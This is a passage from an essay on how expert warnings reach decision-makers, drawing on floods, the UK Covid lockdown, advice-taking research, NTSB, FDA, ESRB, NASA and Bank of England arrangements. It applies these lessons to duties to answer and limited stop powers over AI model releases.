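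Dividing the roles probably lengthened the delay in Chile and the Ahr valley, where the authority waited for a clearer signal than the warning body had given. The division was a smaller problem in Kerr County. In Valencia, the worst communication failures were within the regional government, between its call centre and its crisis meeting and between its technicians and its minister. Merging the weather agency with the regional government would not have fixed them.

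Coughlan de Perez and colleagues reached a compatible result in a study of 12 of the deadliest and costliest weather disasters since 2000. Forecasts existed in every case, and the biggest gaps were in communicating warnings and in the ability to respond. In northern India in 2013, the state government issued its own alert more than 30 hours after the national forecasters. The researchers relied on secondary accounts and did not examine whether separate organisations held the powers to warn and to act.

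Fixed rules can also cause a delay. Jeff Da Costa, a researcher at the University of Reading, studied the July 2021 floods in Luxembourg. Some forecasts had indicated a high probability of extreme rain up to a week ahead, but officials could take measures such as evacuation only after formal thresholds that required near-certainty had been crossed. A pre-agreed trigger removes the handover delay once it is reached, but it can make everyone wait until then. Luxembourg could have added a lower trigger for cheap steps, such as calling in staff and checking flood gates.

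### A slow emergency: the first UK lockdown

During an epidemic the five parts last days or weeks, but even a delay that short can do serious harm. One modeller's witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) gives a doubling time for infections of 3.7 to 4.2 days in mid-March 2020. At that rate, infections multiply by 3.2 to 3.7 in a week.

The government announced voluntary restrictions on 16 March and a mandatory lockdown on 23 March. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*, released with its findings in November 2025, concluded that the response of all four UK governments was "too little, too late" and that lockdown should have come a week earlier. It also accepted that by 23 March the governments were right to impose one.

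Much of the delay came before ministers had clear advice. Because there was too little testing, nobody knew how far the virus had spread, and it was not clear until 13 March that true cases were several times higher than earlier estimates. Assessment was also slow. According to the same witness, an Imperial College group published its first estimate of the share of infected people who would die on 11 February. The official modelling committee wanted comparable figures from several groups and did not report its estimates until after 1 March. Comparing estimates guards against relying on a bad model, but here it took almost three weeks, in which an epidemic can double several times.

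Pym, the BBC's health editor, reported the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's finding that containment had failed by 12 March but that experts did not advise a change because they did not know how widely the virus was spreading. England's chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, had also not wanted the UK to be the first country to abandon containment. At the Inquiry's *22 November 2023* (2023) hearing, counsel put to Whitty that Neil Ferguson of Imperial had already emailed a paper directly to an adviser in the prime minister's office on 10 March because he was keen for the prime minister to see it.

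If ministers had a usable warning on 13 March, the handover delay was at most three days before the first restrictions and ten before the lockdown. The Inquiry estimated deaths over a longer period, and found that an earlier lockdown would have meant about 23,000 fewer in England by 1 July, a reduction of 48 per cent. In *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, the Office for Statistics Regulation objected that the Inquiry's executive summary overstated the certainty of this figure. The regulator also confirmed with Ferguson that the model had moved the first restrictions a week earlier as well as the lockdown.

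That second point affects who is responsible, because moving everything forward puts the voluntary restrictions on 9 March, before the experts had advised a change of policy. Some of the 23,000 deaths are therefore attributable to slow detection and assessment, and ministers could have prevented them only by going further than their scientists advised. In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, Connah replied for the Inquiry that the regulator was not questioning the Inquiry's conclusions on timing, and acknowledged that the summary had condensed and simplified an 800-page report.

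Other researchers disagree about the size of the effect and about whether the lockdown made infections start falling. Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues (2022) estimated in *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* that acting a week earlier would have prevented 34,000 deaths and halved the time in full lockdown. The statistician Simon Wood argued that infections were probably already falling before the lockdown began, which would make the 23,000 figure doubtful. If he is right, voluntary measures and people's own caution reduced infections more than the Inquiry's model estimated, though starting these earlier could still have saved lives.

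*Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response* (2024) raises a different objection, arguing that large economic shocks also shorten lives, so the measures may not prove to have saved lives overall. It adds that restrictions cost far more per year of life saved than the £30,000 that the health service usually accepts for a treatment. Even with a perfect epidemic model, ministers would still have had to decide whether to accept that price. The Inquiry found that a lack of clearly stated government objectives had hampered the scientific advisers. They were estimating the effects of policies without knowing what the government most wanted to avoid.

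The autumn of 2020 is a clearer example of a slow response to advice. By then detection and assessment had improved, and the danger was no longer new. The Welsh Government received advice on 5 October that it needed further restrictions, and its two-week "firebreak" began 18 days later, on 23 October. That interval includes any time needed to put the restrictions into effect. The Inquiry has recommended clearer structures for emergency decisions and a wider choice of experts, and the UK government (2026) published its response on 25 March 2026.

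### What a fair comparison would need

All these cases became famous because people died, so they are poor evidence of how often handovers fail. Suppose officials receive 200 serious warnings and respond quickly to 180 and slowly to 20. If disaster follows 5 per cent of the quick responses and half of the slow ones, 9 disasters will follow quick responses and 10 will follow slow ones. An investigator who reads only the inquiries into these disasters will find a slow response in more than half of them, although officials responded slowly to only 10 per cent of the warnings.

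Successful handovers seldom lead to an inquiry. When another great earthquake struck Chile in September 2015, about a million people left the coast and about 15 died. In Valencia, the authorities suspended classes during a red warning eleven months after the flood, and Notife's *Alerta roja en Valencia* reported little damage. The suspension might have been a quick response that worked or an unnecessary precaution. A study that left out unnecessary precautions would make acting quickly seem to have no downside.

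Some of the best evidence may come from comparing places that made different decisions in the same disaster. Requena, west of Valencia, flooded early on the day of the disaster, and its former mayor testified that nobody died there because the municipality had warned residents (Diari València's *Former Requena Mayor Declares Dana Did Not Cause Victims*). She had an obvious interest in saying so, and differences in terrain meant that other towns faced different floods. Still, a researcher could compare every municipality under the same red warning, adjusting for how deep the water was and when it arrived.

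A fair test of divided roles would start with a list of warnings above a fixed level of severity, chosen without regard to what happened next. It would record the five times for each warning and the cost of any response that proved unnecessary. People who did not know the death toll would judge when each warning became usable. The researcher could then compare places where one body issues both warnings and orders with places where two bodies divide these roles, matching them by hazard, notice, time of day, alert technology and staff training. The researcher could also compare a country before and after it changed its arrangements, provided it did not introduce phone alerts in the same year.

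Few public bodies keep such records, so inquiries have to reconstruct the times from call logs and memory. AI companies and evaluators could more easily log the five times for every serious finding and drill, including those that end with a decision to do nothing.

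## Making the authority answer a warning

A warning can arrive in time and still be given too little weight. The district administration in the Ahr valley had the highest-level flood warning for almost six hours before it told people to leave. In the delegation models, an authority discounts advice because it knows the expert is biased. But psychologists have found that people also discount good advice from advisers who have no reason to mislead them.

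### How much weight people give to advice

Psychologists study this with the judge-advisor experiment. One person, the judge, estimates a quantity, such as the value of the coins in a jar. The judge then sees an adviser's estimate and may revise the first answer. The weight of advice is the share of the distance between the two estimates that the judge moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

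Suppose an executive thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that criminals will misuse a new model. Her evaluators say 30 per cent, and she settles on 16. She has moved 6 points across a 20-point gap, so she has given their advice a weight of 0.3. If her threshold for holding the model back is 18 per cent, she releases it. Had she given both estimates equal weight, she would have reached 20 per cent and held it back.

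People typically give advice a weight of about 0.3, according to *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, which cites Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, among others. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, combined 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. They found an average weight of 0.32 when the description of the adviser suggested poor advice, 0.37 when it was neutral and 0.48 when it suggested good advice.

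Whether a weight of 0.48 on the adviser's estimate is too low depends on how much more accurate the adviser is than the judge. Suppose neither person tends to guess too high or too low, and their errors are unrelated. If the judge's average squared error is 1 and the adviser's is A, putting weight w on the adviser's estimate gives a final average squared error of (1 − w)² + w²A.

| Weight of advice | Error if the adviser is as accurate as the judge (A = 1) | Error if the adviser is much better (A = 0.25) |
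|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.20 |

When an adviser is only as accurate as the person being advised, giving the advice a weight of 0.3 captures most of the benefit, so the usual discount does little harm. But when the adviser is much more accurate, the best weight is 0.8, and someone who gives the advice only 0.48 makes an error about 60 per cent larger than necessary. An authority that treats its technical staff's advice as one more opinion to average with its own therefore wastes much of what they know.

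People probably discount advice for several reasons at once. They know their own reasons for a judgment but often can't see the adviser's, and they may stay too close to their first guess. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* describes both explanations, and *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* attributes discounting to people's confidence in their own first answer combined with low trust in the advice. Yaniv and Kleinberger found that people form an opinion of an adviser quickly, and that a good reputation may be easier to lose than to gain. An evaluator whose first serious warning turns out to be a false alarm could therefore lose trust that is hard to win back.

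Some discounting of advice may be sensible outside the laboratory. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* argues that participants bring habits from a world where trusting people too readily can have very bad consequences. An executive who hears from lobbyists and rivals as well as evaluators needs some of that caution, but it will also make her underrate her evaluators unless she can tell whom to believe.

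### What a sense of power does to advice

The people who receive warnings about AI usually have more power than the people who write them. *Power, Competitiveness, and Advice Taking* (Tost, Gino and Larrick, 2012) tested whether feeling powerful changes how people use advice. In the first experiment, 107 students guessed the weights of three people from photographs. Some then wrote about a time when they had power over someone, others about a time when someone had power over them, and a control group about a trip to the supermarket. Everyone then saw another person's estimates, all within 5 per cent of the truth, and could revise their own. Students who had recalled having power ignored the advice completely in 66 per cent of their judgments, compared with 34 per cent in the control group and 26 per cent among those who had recalled lacking power.

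Two more experiments varied the quality of the adviser. In one, with 132 students, the average weight of advice was 0.14 among those primed to feel powerful and 0.63 among those primed to feel powerless. In the other, with 199 students, some learned that their adviser had been among the top 5 per cent of performers in an earlier session. The powerless group ignored this expert in 7 per cent of judgments and an average performer in 31 per cent. The powerful group ignored the expert in 56 per cent and the average performer in 53 per cent, so the adviser's record made no real difference to them. They also reported feeling more competitive when the adviser was an expert. In a fourth experiment, encouraging powerful participants to feel cooperative made them give experts more weight than novices.

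These effects are very large for a few sentences of writing, and there is particular reason to be cautious about the data. Harvard University found that Francesca Gino had committed research misconduct in other papers, which she denies. She was involved in collecting the data for all four of these experiments, according to Many Co-Authors, a project that traces where the data in her papers came from. The project publishes co-authors' answers without checking them. Her involvement does not show that anything is wrong with this paper, but it makes independent evidence more important.

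*The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (See, Morrison and colleagues, 2011) reports a separate set of studies, run without Gino, that found a smaller effect in the same direction. In an experiment with 254 adults, the advice was the correct answer, rounded to the nearest dollar, but its average weight was only 0.19 in the powerful group, 0.26 in the control group and 0.28 in the powerless group. In another, 126 students estimated university tuition fees with advice of varying quality. The powerful group's final estimates were wrong by $10,015 on average and the powerless group's by $8,748, a difference that could fairly easily be chance. If the students had averaged their own figures with the advice, these errors would have fallen to $8,473 and $8,250.

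This used the same kind of writing exercise as the 2012 paper but was not a replication of it. Other findings about feelings of power have not held up. Cusack, Vezenkova and colleagues (2015), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Burgmer & Englich (2012)*, found little or no effect on motor skill, such as golf putting, where an earlier paper had reported a substantial one. But See and colleagues also surveyed 208 incoming business school students. Those who rated themselves as more powerful at work took less advice, according to their co-workers. The survey cannot show that power caused the difference, since people who ignore advice may also be more likely to seek power or to claim it.

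Power probably does make people somewhat less willing to take advice, but nobody has measured how much it affects a minister or chief executive. Designing a safeguard doesn't require an exact figure, because even people who don't feel especially powerful give good advice too little weight. For the same reason, it would be unwise to rely on picking an open-minded person for the job. A duty to answer requires the authority, within a set time, either to accept a recommendation or to publish its reasons for refusing it.

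### Three bodies that recommend and cannot command

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and recommends ways to prevent more of them. It can't order anyone to follow its recommendations. But when it addresses one to the Secretary of Transportation, federal law gives the secretary 90 days to reply in writing. The secretary must say whether the department will adopt the recommendation in full, in part or not at all, and give a timetable for adopting it or reasons for refusing. The public can read both the recommendation and the reply. The requirement covers the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which is part of the department, but not the airlines, manufacturers and state governments that also receive recommendations.

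The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) consults committees of outside experts on some of the drugs it reviews. The committees usually vote in public before the agency decides. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), founded after the 2008 financial crisis, watches for dangers to the EU's financial system as a whole. Governments and supervisors that receive one of its recommendations must "act or explain", either reporting what they have done or justifying doing nothing.

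| | NTSB | FDA committees | ESRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must respond | Secretary of Transportation | The FDA official responsible for the matter | The government or supervisor addressed |
| Deadline | 90 days | 90 days | Set in each recommendation |
| What the response must contain | Full adoption, partial adoption or refusal, with a timetable or reasons | The decision, or why there is none yet | Action taken, or a justification for inaction |
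| Who receives it | The board and the public | The people affected, mainly the drug's maker | The ESRB and the EU's political institutions |
| If the response is poor | The board records it as unacceptable | No set consequence | The ESRB tells the recipient and the Council, and may go public |

The NTSB says recipients have adopted more than four-fifths of its recommendations since 1967, though some took decades. In 1970, after a fatal train collision in Connecticut, the board called for automatic systems that would stop a train when its crew failed to. Congress did not require railways to install them until 2008, after another collision killed 25 people in California, and the railways finished in December 2020. By then the board had counted more than 150 accidents that such systems could have prevented, in which more than 300 people died.

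Cost explains some of these delays. A fuel tank explosion destroyed TWA Flight 800 in July 1996, and in December the board recommended reducing the flammable vapour in airliners' tanks. Industry advisers to the FAA considered the available systems too expensive for the benefit. FAA engineers later developed a simpler one, and in 2008 the agency issued a rule that gave airlines until 2017 to modify existing aircraft. The refusal on cost was at least useful here, because engineers then knew which problem to solve.

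### Before and after the Washington collision

On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Since 2008, the NTSB had recommended equipment that shows crews the positions nearby aircraft transmit. The FAA required most aircraft in busy airspace to transmit their positions from 2020, but did not require them to carry receivers. The NTSB later estimated that a receiver could have alerted the jet's crew about a minute before the collision.

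The helicopter route was a more specific danger. Investigators found 85 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when a helicopter and a commercial aircraft near the airport came within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The FAA already had this data. In 2022 a local working group had asked the agency to add a caution to the helicopter chart, but it refused. The law did not require the secretary to answer that request in writing because it came from the FAA's own working group, not the board. When the duty to answer covers only an outside body, the people closest to a danger can have no right to a reply.

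The FAA restricted helicopters near the airport within two days of the collision. On 11 March the board issued urgent recommendations to close part of the route when planes were using certain runways and to find an alternative. The transportation secretary accepted them the same day, but this is a poor measure of the handover delay because the board was largely asking the agency to make permanent a restriction it had already imposed. In January 2026 the board criticised the FAA for where it had put the route and for failing to act on earlier warnings, and made 50 new recommendations. The urgent recommendations would count as successes in an acceptance rate, even though they came too late to prevent the collision.

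### Agreement is not the same as influence

The FDA's record shows how hard it is to tell whether advice has changed anything. Researchers at Harvard Medical School found that the agency's later decisions matched 88 per cent of its advisory committees' votes from 2010 to 2021. The agency approved 97 per cent of drugs after a favourable vote, but refused only 67 per cent after an unfavourable one.

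In an earlier count covering 2008 to 2015, a team at Yale found that the agency disagreed with its committees in 22 per cent of cases, and that the agency was stricter in most of those disagreements. The difference may come partly from what each team counted and when it stopped counting. If the agency first rejects a drug that its committee liked and approves it two years later, one researcher may record a disagreement and another an agreement.

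An agreement rate of 88 per cent doesn't mean that the committees influenced 88 per cent of decisions. If a committee and an agency each independently favoured three-quarters of drugs, they would still agree 62.5 per cent of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). Real committees also see the same trial results as the agency and receive a briefing from its staff, so the agency may be influencing the committees. The agency also chooses which drugs to send them, and the number of meetings fell by more than half between 2012 and 2021.

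The Alzheimer's drug aducanumab shows what can happen when an authority and its advisers disagree. In November 2020 the FDA's advisory committee considered whether one favourable trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members said no, one was uncertain and nobody said yes. In June 2021 the FDA approved the drug anyway, under a different procedure that allows approval if a drug affects something likely to predict a benefit, in this case protein deposits in the brain. The agency had not asked the committee about that procedure. Three members resigned. The agency published its reasons, so a duty to give reasons would not by itself have prevented the decision. A rule requiring the authority to go back to its advisers when it changes the question would have come closer to preventing it.

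Counting only closed cases can also make both a safety body and the recipients of its recommendations look more successful. If the body makes 100 recommendations, recipients might carry out 60, refuse 15 and leave 25 open. The body can then report that recipients accepted 80 per cent of the closed cases, though they have carried out only 60 per cent of all the recommendations.

Recommendations also differ in value. Suppose 90 cheap measures would each save one life and ten expensive ones would each save 50. A company that adopts only the cheap ones has an acceptance rate of 90 per cent but saves only 90 of 590 lives. A safety body whose reputation depends on that rate may stop proposing the ten expensive measures. The rate would then rise to 100 per cent, but the company would save no more lives.

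Late compliance is also easy to miss. In 2016 the ESRB recommended that national authorities close gaps in their data on property markets, and in 2019 it postponed the deadlines because many authorities could not meet them. It also warned eight countries about their housing markets in 2016, but the act-or-explain requirement applies only to recommendations. Nearly three years later it sent formal recommendations to six of the eight. Central bank governors sit on the board that approves these recommendations and assesses the replies. Their own countries may receive recommendations later, so they have a reason to assess each other's replies generously.

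A duty to answer may still be useful. The written record let Congress see how long the railways had been waiting, and let journalists ask about the Washington route. But nobody can tell from an acceptance rate how many recommendations the recipients would have followed without the duty. The NTSB's recommendations to companies and states, which carry no 90-day rule, would make a natural comparison, though a researcher would have to allow for the fact that an airline can change its training manual more easily than the FAA can make a rule.

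### Writing the duty

The deadline for answering a warning should depend on when the danger becomes hard to reverse. A 90-day deadline would be useless for an AI model due for release in two weeks. For a hosted model already in use, the authority might have 48 hours to say whether it will restrict access and two weeks to give full reasons. For an open-weight model, the authority has to answer before the weights are published. A reply that accepts a recommendation should also include a date for finishing the work, because the long delay in the fuel tank case came after the first letter. If the work isn't finished by that date, the authority should have to explain itself again.

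The person who signs the answer to a warning should have the power and budget to carry out the recommendation. At an AI company this would usually be the executive who approves releases, with a deputy who can sign when she is away. If a policy team signs, the executive can later say she never saw the warning. A public authority needs a named signatory for the same reason. An adviser such as the EU's scientific panel on AI needs to know who that is before it sends an alert.

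The authority can use the cost-loss rule to answer a warning by saying which of the rule's inputs it disputes. This is better than replying that the company "takes safety seriously," which gives no reason. The authority may think the harm is less likely than the evaluators do, or that the proposed measure is less effective. It may also legitimately agree about the risk but consider the delay too expensive, in which case it should give its own figure for the cost and its own action threshold. A second evaluator can check a claim about probability, while a claim about acceptable risk should go to whoever set the company's or the country's limit. The authority might also propose another measure, which the warning body should be allowed to assess in public, much as the NTSB marks replies as acceptable or not.

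Since people tend to stay close to their first guess, the form shouldn't ask the executive for her own estimate until she has read the evaluators' reasons. Once she has decided, she should record her figure next to theirs. After a few dozen decisions, an auditor could see whether her figures always fall near the number that allows the release.

Publication needs more care for AI than for aviation. A report on how to get round a model's safeguards could help an attacker, so the public version may have to leave out the method until someone has fixed the weakness. The company could still publish the date, the general kind of harm, the recommendation and the decision, and give the full report to an outside body. If the company alone decides what is too sensitive to publish, it will be tempted to withhold anything embarrassing. Evaluators may also soften their findings if they know that every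 sentence could become public, though they may do the same in private reports to keep their access.

Too many recommendations would defeat the purpose of the system, because an executive who has to answer 300 a month will have an assistant send a standard letter. The duty to answer should apply only to findings above a level of severity agreed beforehand, and the warning body should have to rank them. Company staff should be able to start the same procedure, perhaps with the support of two or three colleagues to discourage trivial complaints.

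The rules should also say what happens if the authority doesn't reply, because otherwise it can avoid writing a refusal by staying silent. Under the mildest rule, silence counts as a refusal without reasons and is published the day after the deadline. A stronger rule passes the decision to someone higher, such as the company's board or a regulator. Under the strongest, silence counts as acceptance, and the recommended measure takes effect until the authority gives a reasoned refusal. That would be excessive for a proposal to rewrite a training manual, but it is reasonable for a recommendation to postpone publishing a model's weights, because silence would delay publication only until the authority wrote its reasons for refusing.

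## Giving experts a limited power to stop

An executive with a strict duty to answer her evaluators' warning can still publish careful reasons for rejecting it and release the model the same day. A power to stop would let the evaluators halt the release first and argue about it afterwards. The delegation models support giving experts discretion within limits, but they cannot show how managers, ministers and voters will respond once the experts have used it. NASA, the Bank of England and American public health officers have all held some version of this power.

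### Challenger and Columbia

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. Rubber rings sealed the joints in the boosters, and in cold weather the rubber might be too stiff to close a gap. NASA's booster managers disputed the advice. Thiokol's managers then discussed it privately, and one of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The managers reversed the recommendation over their engineers' objections. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and all seven people aboard died.

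A presidential commission found that the senior NASA officials who approved the Challenger launch had not known about the engineers' objections. A right to halt the countdown would have helped the engineers, but so would a way to bypass their managers and reach those officials.

In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam struck Columbia's left wing during launch. Engineers wanted military images of the wing to check for damage, but managers cancelled the request. The wing failed when the shuttle re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, killing another seven astronauts. Warwick reported in FlightGlobal that the accident board found a "broken safety culture" in which safety was losing out to cost and schedule. Board member Stephen Turcotte said that "the programme should not be deciding its own margins".

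The board called for an independent technical authority. According to the recommendation, published by Spaceflight Now, the authority would set technical standards for the shuttle, and only it could waive them. It would also decide which events counted as anomalies and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost.

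### What NASA's technical authority can refuse

NASA has three kinds of technical authority, for engineering, safety and health, rather than a single separate body (NASA's *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority*, 2023). The Administrator, who heads NASA, delegates this power to senior specialists such as the chief engineer. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs*, written a few years after the accident, adds that the holders' funding has to be independent of the programmes they check.

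A NASA programme needs a technical authority's agreement to depart from a requirement that the authority has set. Under NASA's *Waiver FAQs*, a refusal binds the programme manager, who can accept it or ask for a higher-level review. If the manager asks for a review, the dispute moves up both the programme and technical chains of command until someone settles it, reaching the Administrator if necessary. Any employee can also start a "formal dissent" against a decision they believe is contrary to NASA's interests and important enough for senior managers to review.

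A technical authority can therefore stop a programme manager but not the Administrator, who also answers for NASA's budget and launch dates. This is reasonable when one programme is pressing to launch, but it gives little protection when the whole agency is.

Keeping the money separate has also taken work. NASA funds its technical authority offices from an agency-wide account, described in its *Safety, Security, and Mission Services*, rather than from any programme's budget. But in 2018 an internal review approved a plan to identify the minimum core of independently funded posts and look for gaps, according to a decision memo from NASA (2018). Another safeguard introduced after Columbia became less independent. NASA had required review boards to examine its projects at set stages, and an office with its own staff ran the boards until 2015, when the agency closed it and gave the job to the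 mission directorates and centres, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General (2025).

### Starliner, 2024

In June 2024 two astronauts flew to the International Space Station on the first crewed test of Boeing's Starliner. Five thrusters failed on the approach, and the spacecraft could not move forward until some of them recovered. NASA spent much of the summer deciding whether the crew could safely return in it. In August all three technical authorities joined a unanimous decision to bring it back empty, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA: Starliner Will Return Empty*. Another thruster failed on the way down, and anyone aboard would have died if its one remaining backup had failed too.

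The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which advises NASA and Congress, praised the decision in its *Annual Report 2024* (2025). It found that the technical authorities had an appropriate voice and that NASA had demanded proof that the return was safe. But a later investigation, which drew on 66 interviews, found that some staff felt they had to prove the spacecraft unsafe. The Space Review's *We failed them* reports that interviewees also described shouting in meetings and a management style that discouraged dissent. The panel had watched some of the formal meetings and was right about the outcome, but the interviews are better evidence of how hard it was for an engineer to object.

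Bringing Starliner home empty was also a relatively easy decision, because a SpaceX capsule could collect the crew and the parts of the test that required people aboard were complete once the spacecraft had docked. The decision to launch was a harder test of the technical authority, and NASA did much worse. The agency accepted the risk of thruster trouble although thrusters had failed on both uncrewed test flights. The panel could not tell how a backup requirement for the crew module's thrusters had been waived, apparently without the data to justify it. Controlling waivers was one of the main reasons for having a technical authority. NASA has since admitted that its wish to have two companies that could carry astronauts influenced engineering and operational decisions.

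The formal dissent process also had a gap, because it began only after a decision and could not help an engineer who gave up during the weeks of argument beforehand. The Space Review reported that when rumours of dissents spread in 2024, officials answered that NASA had not yet reached a decision, so there was nothing to dissent from.

The safety panel was more critical a year later. SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit* quotes the panel's finding that nobody had declared a mishap during the flight, which left staff confused about who had the authority to decide. The Columbia board had wanted the technical authority to decide what counted as an anomaly. The panel also found that NASA had bought Starliner flights as a service, which hindered its technical oversight of a spacecraft still in development. Experts with a right to refuse can use it much less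 effectively when the company they are checking has most of the data.

### The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee

Before the 2008 financial crisis, the Bank of England could warn about risks to the financial system but do little else about them. It reported that investors were underpricing risk and that banks relied heavily on short-term borrowing, though it also described the British financial system as resilient. A different body supervised individual banks. The UK government (2012) concluded that no authority had had the responsibility or the means to deal with risks to the system as a whole.

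Parliament gave that job to a new Financial Policy Committee within the Bank. The Bank of England's *The contribution of the Financial Policy Committee to UK financial stability* lists its members as six Bank executives, the head of the Financial Conduct Authority, five outsiders and a Treasury representative who cannot vote. The committee can recommend almost anything. According to the Bank's *Financial Policy Committee*, the two financial regulators must either carry out a "comply or explain" recommendation or publicly explain why not. The committee can also order the regulators to act on a short list of measures, which cover banks' capital, their leverage and some kinds of mortgage limit.

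In 2014, the committee used its power to recommend when it asked the regulators to stop lenders from making more than 15 per cent of their new mortgages at 4.5 or more times the borrower's income. The regulators agreed. The committee can also loosen a measure, and it has since recommended letting individual lenders make a larger share of these loans, according to a letter from the Bank of England (2025).

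In 2021, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC) used its power to direct one of the regulators to impose a minimum leverage ratio of 3.25 per cent on major banks, as set out in *Final FPC Direction and Recommendation over the leverage ratio*. A bank with £100 billion of loans and other exposures therefore needs at least £3.25 billion of high-quality capital, mostly shareholders' money, to absorb losses.

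Under the *Bank of England Act 1998* (1998), a direction can last for a set period or until the committee revokes it, but it cannot specify how or by when the regulator must carry it out. That restriction suits capital rules, which banks may need years to meet, but it would make a direction useless for halting an AI release. The *Financial Services Act 2012* (2012) lets the Treasury make recommendations to the committee, which must give written reasons if it declines them. Parliament receives a copy of the exchange, so elected ministers can put pressure on the committee but must do so in public.

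The list of powers has grown gradually. The committee asked for powers over mortgages, and ministers agreed to grant them (UK government, *Government confirms new powers for Bank of England*, 2015). But a list of powers may not cover the next danger. In 2018 the committee examined the risk that pension funds' use of derivatives might leave them short of cash, but its powers of direction did not cover those funds. When the funds did run short in September 2022, the Bank had to buy £19 billion of government bonds to calm the market.

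It is hard to say how many crises the committee has prevented, because British banks have also had to meet tougher international rules since 2008. But the committee has kept its powers and gained more, whereas many American health officers lost theirs.

### American public health officers

Long before Covid-19, state laws let appointed health officers, many of them doctors, isolate sick people and close dangerous premises. On 16 March 2020, officers in six counties around San Francisco Bay ordered nearly 7 million people to stay at home. California's governor extended a similar order to the whole state three days later. Most states soon had a stay-at-home order, usually from the governor. *Following the Science?* reports that 42 of the 50 governors issued one within 19 days.

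Many legislatures then reduced these powers. The Center for Public Health Law Research (2023) counted 65 laws in 25 states that limited emergency authority between January 2021 and 20 May 2022, and 17 laws in 12 states that strengthened public health powers. The Center's earlier count (2022) found only 21 states because it covered only new limits on state executives' emergency orders. Fourteen of those 21 states limited the governor, state officials and local officials alike, so legislators were not only punishing experts.

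A typical law puts an end date on an order or requires an elected official to approve it. LawAtlas (2022) cites Utah as an example of the first and North Dakota of the second. Kansas also lets a county replace the governor's order with a weaker one. Utah's time limit is sensible if officers can still act at once, while North Dakota's rule hands the decision to one more person when speed matters most. The Kansas rule is harder to defend for an infectious disease, because people in the next county bear some of the risk.

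Courts also reduced these powers. *Engaging Community-Based Organizations to Address Barriers in Public Health Programs* describes a Missouri ruling in November 2021 that local health departments' orders to control Covid-19 violated the state constitution. After the ruling, one county stopped investigating an outbreak of a different respiratory virus at a daycare centre. The backlash against a broad use of emergency powers had also curtailed a routine power that few people would have objected to.

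Nobody knows how much harm the new limits will do. The Petrie-Flom Center (2022), a health law centre at Harvard, acknowledged that the research was not yet conclusive or complete. It also can't be shown that a time limit in the original laws would have prevented the backlash, since the pandemic divided Americans by party.

| | NASA technical authorities | Financial Policy Committee | US health officers in 2020 |
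|---|---|---|---|
| What they could do | Refuse to waive technical requirements | Order regulators to set certain limits on banks | Close premises and restrict movement |
| Who felt the effects | One programme | Banks and some borrowers | Almost everyone |
| How long it lasted | Until someone higher overruled it | A set period, or until the committee revoked it | Often no fixed limit |
| What happened to the power | Still in force, but weak against agency-wide pressure | Extended | Reduced in many states |

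### Designing a stop power for AI

The rules should list the activities that experts can halt. For a frontier model, these might be publishing the weights, opening access to more customers or continuing a training run. The procedure for halting publication should be the easiest, because publication is irreversible. A list may omit the next danger, as it did with pension funds, so the experts could also have a reserve power to stop anything else for 48 hours.

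**Duration.** A short hold can be worth its cost even when a long one might not be. In the invented release decision, a three-month delay cost $50 million, and the chance of a $10 billion attack was equally likely to be 0.1 or 2 per cent. Suppose a two-week test would show which figure is right. If the cost of delay builds up evenly, waiting for the test would cost just under $8 million.

| Choice | Expected cost |
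|---|---|
| Release now | $105 million |
| Hold for three months | $50 million |
| Hold for two weeks, test, then hold for the full three months only if the risk is 2 per cent | About $34 million |

This gives experts a good reason to stop a release briefly, even when they can't yet justify a long delay. The advantage would be smaller if the test were unreliable or if a two-week delay lost the company an important contract.

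Engineers working on Challenger and Columbia, like some on Starliner, had to prove that something was dangerous. An evaluator should not have to do that to start a two-week hold. The evaluator should only have to show a specific test result that someone else could reproduce, or show that the company has skipped a test it had agreed to run. A general feeling of unease should not be enough. A longer hold needs stronger evidence, including an estimate of the harm and an explanation of how waiting would reduce it.

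**Extending or lifting a hold.** The experts should be able to start a hold alone, but someone accountable for the consequences of delay should decide whether to extend it. At a company this might be a board committee, and for a public body a minister or regulator. Whoever decides must also be able to lift the hold early, with written reasons. If nobody decides before the time runs out, a hold on a hosted model could lapse, but a hold on publishing weights should continue until somebody does. The experts should need a new finding to start another hold on the same model, or they could keep renewing a two-week hold until it lasted six months.

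**Appeal.** A company needs a quick way to challenge a hold, such as an appeal to a panel that must rule within five days. The activity should stay stopped during the appeal, because otherwise a company could resume it just by appealing. Evaluators should also be able to appeal if their own manager refuses to start a hold, following the example of NASA's rules, which let both sides take a dispute higher.

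**Protection from dismissal.** An expert who can lose her job for stopping a release has much less power in practice than under the rules. NASA pays its technical authorities separately from the programmes they check, but they still depend on the Administrator. The outside members of the Financial Policy Committee serve fixed three-year terms. An AI company could appoint its chief evaluator for a fixed term and require a board vote to remove her. It would also have to protect her pay and her team's budget, because an executive can make her job impossible without dismissing her.

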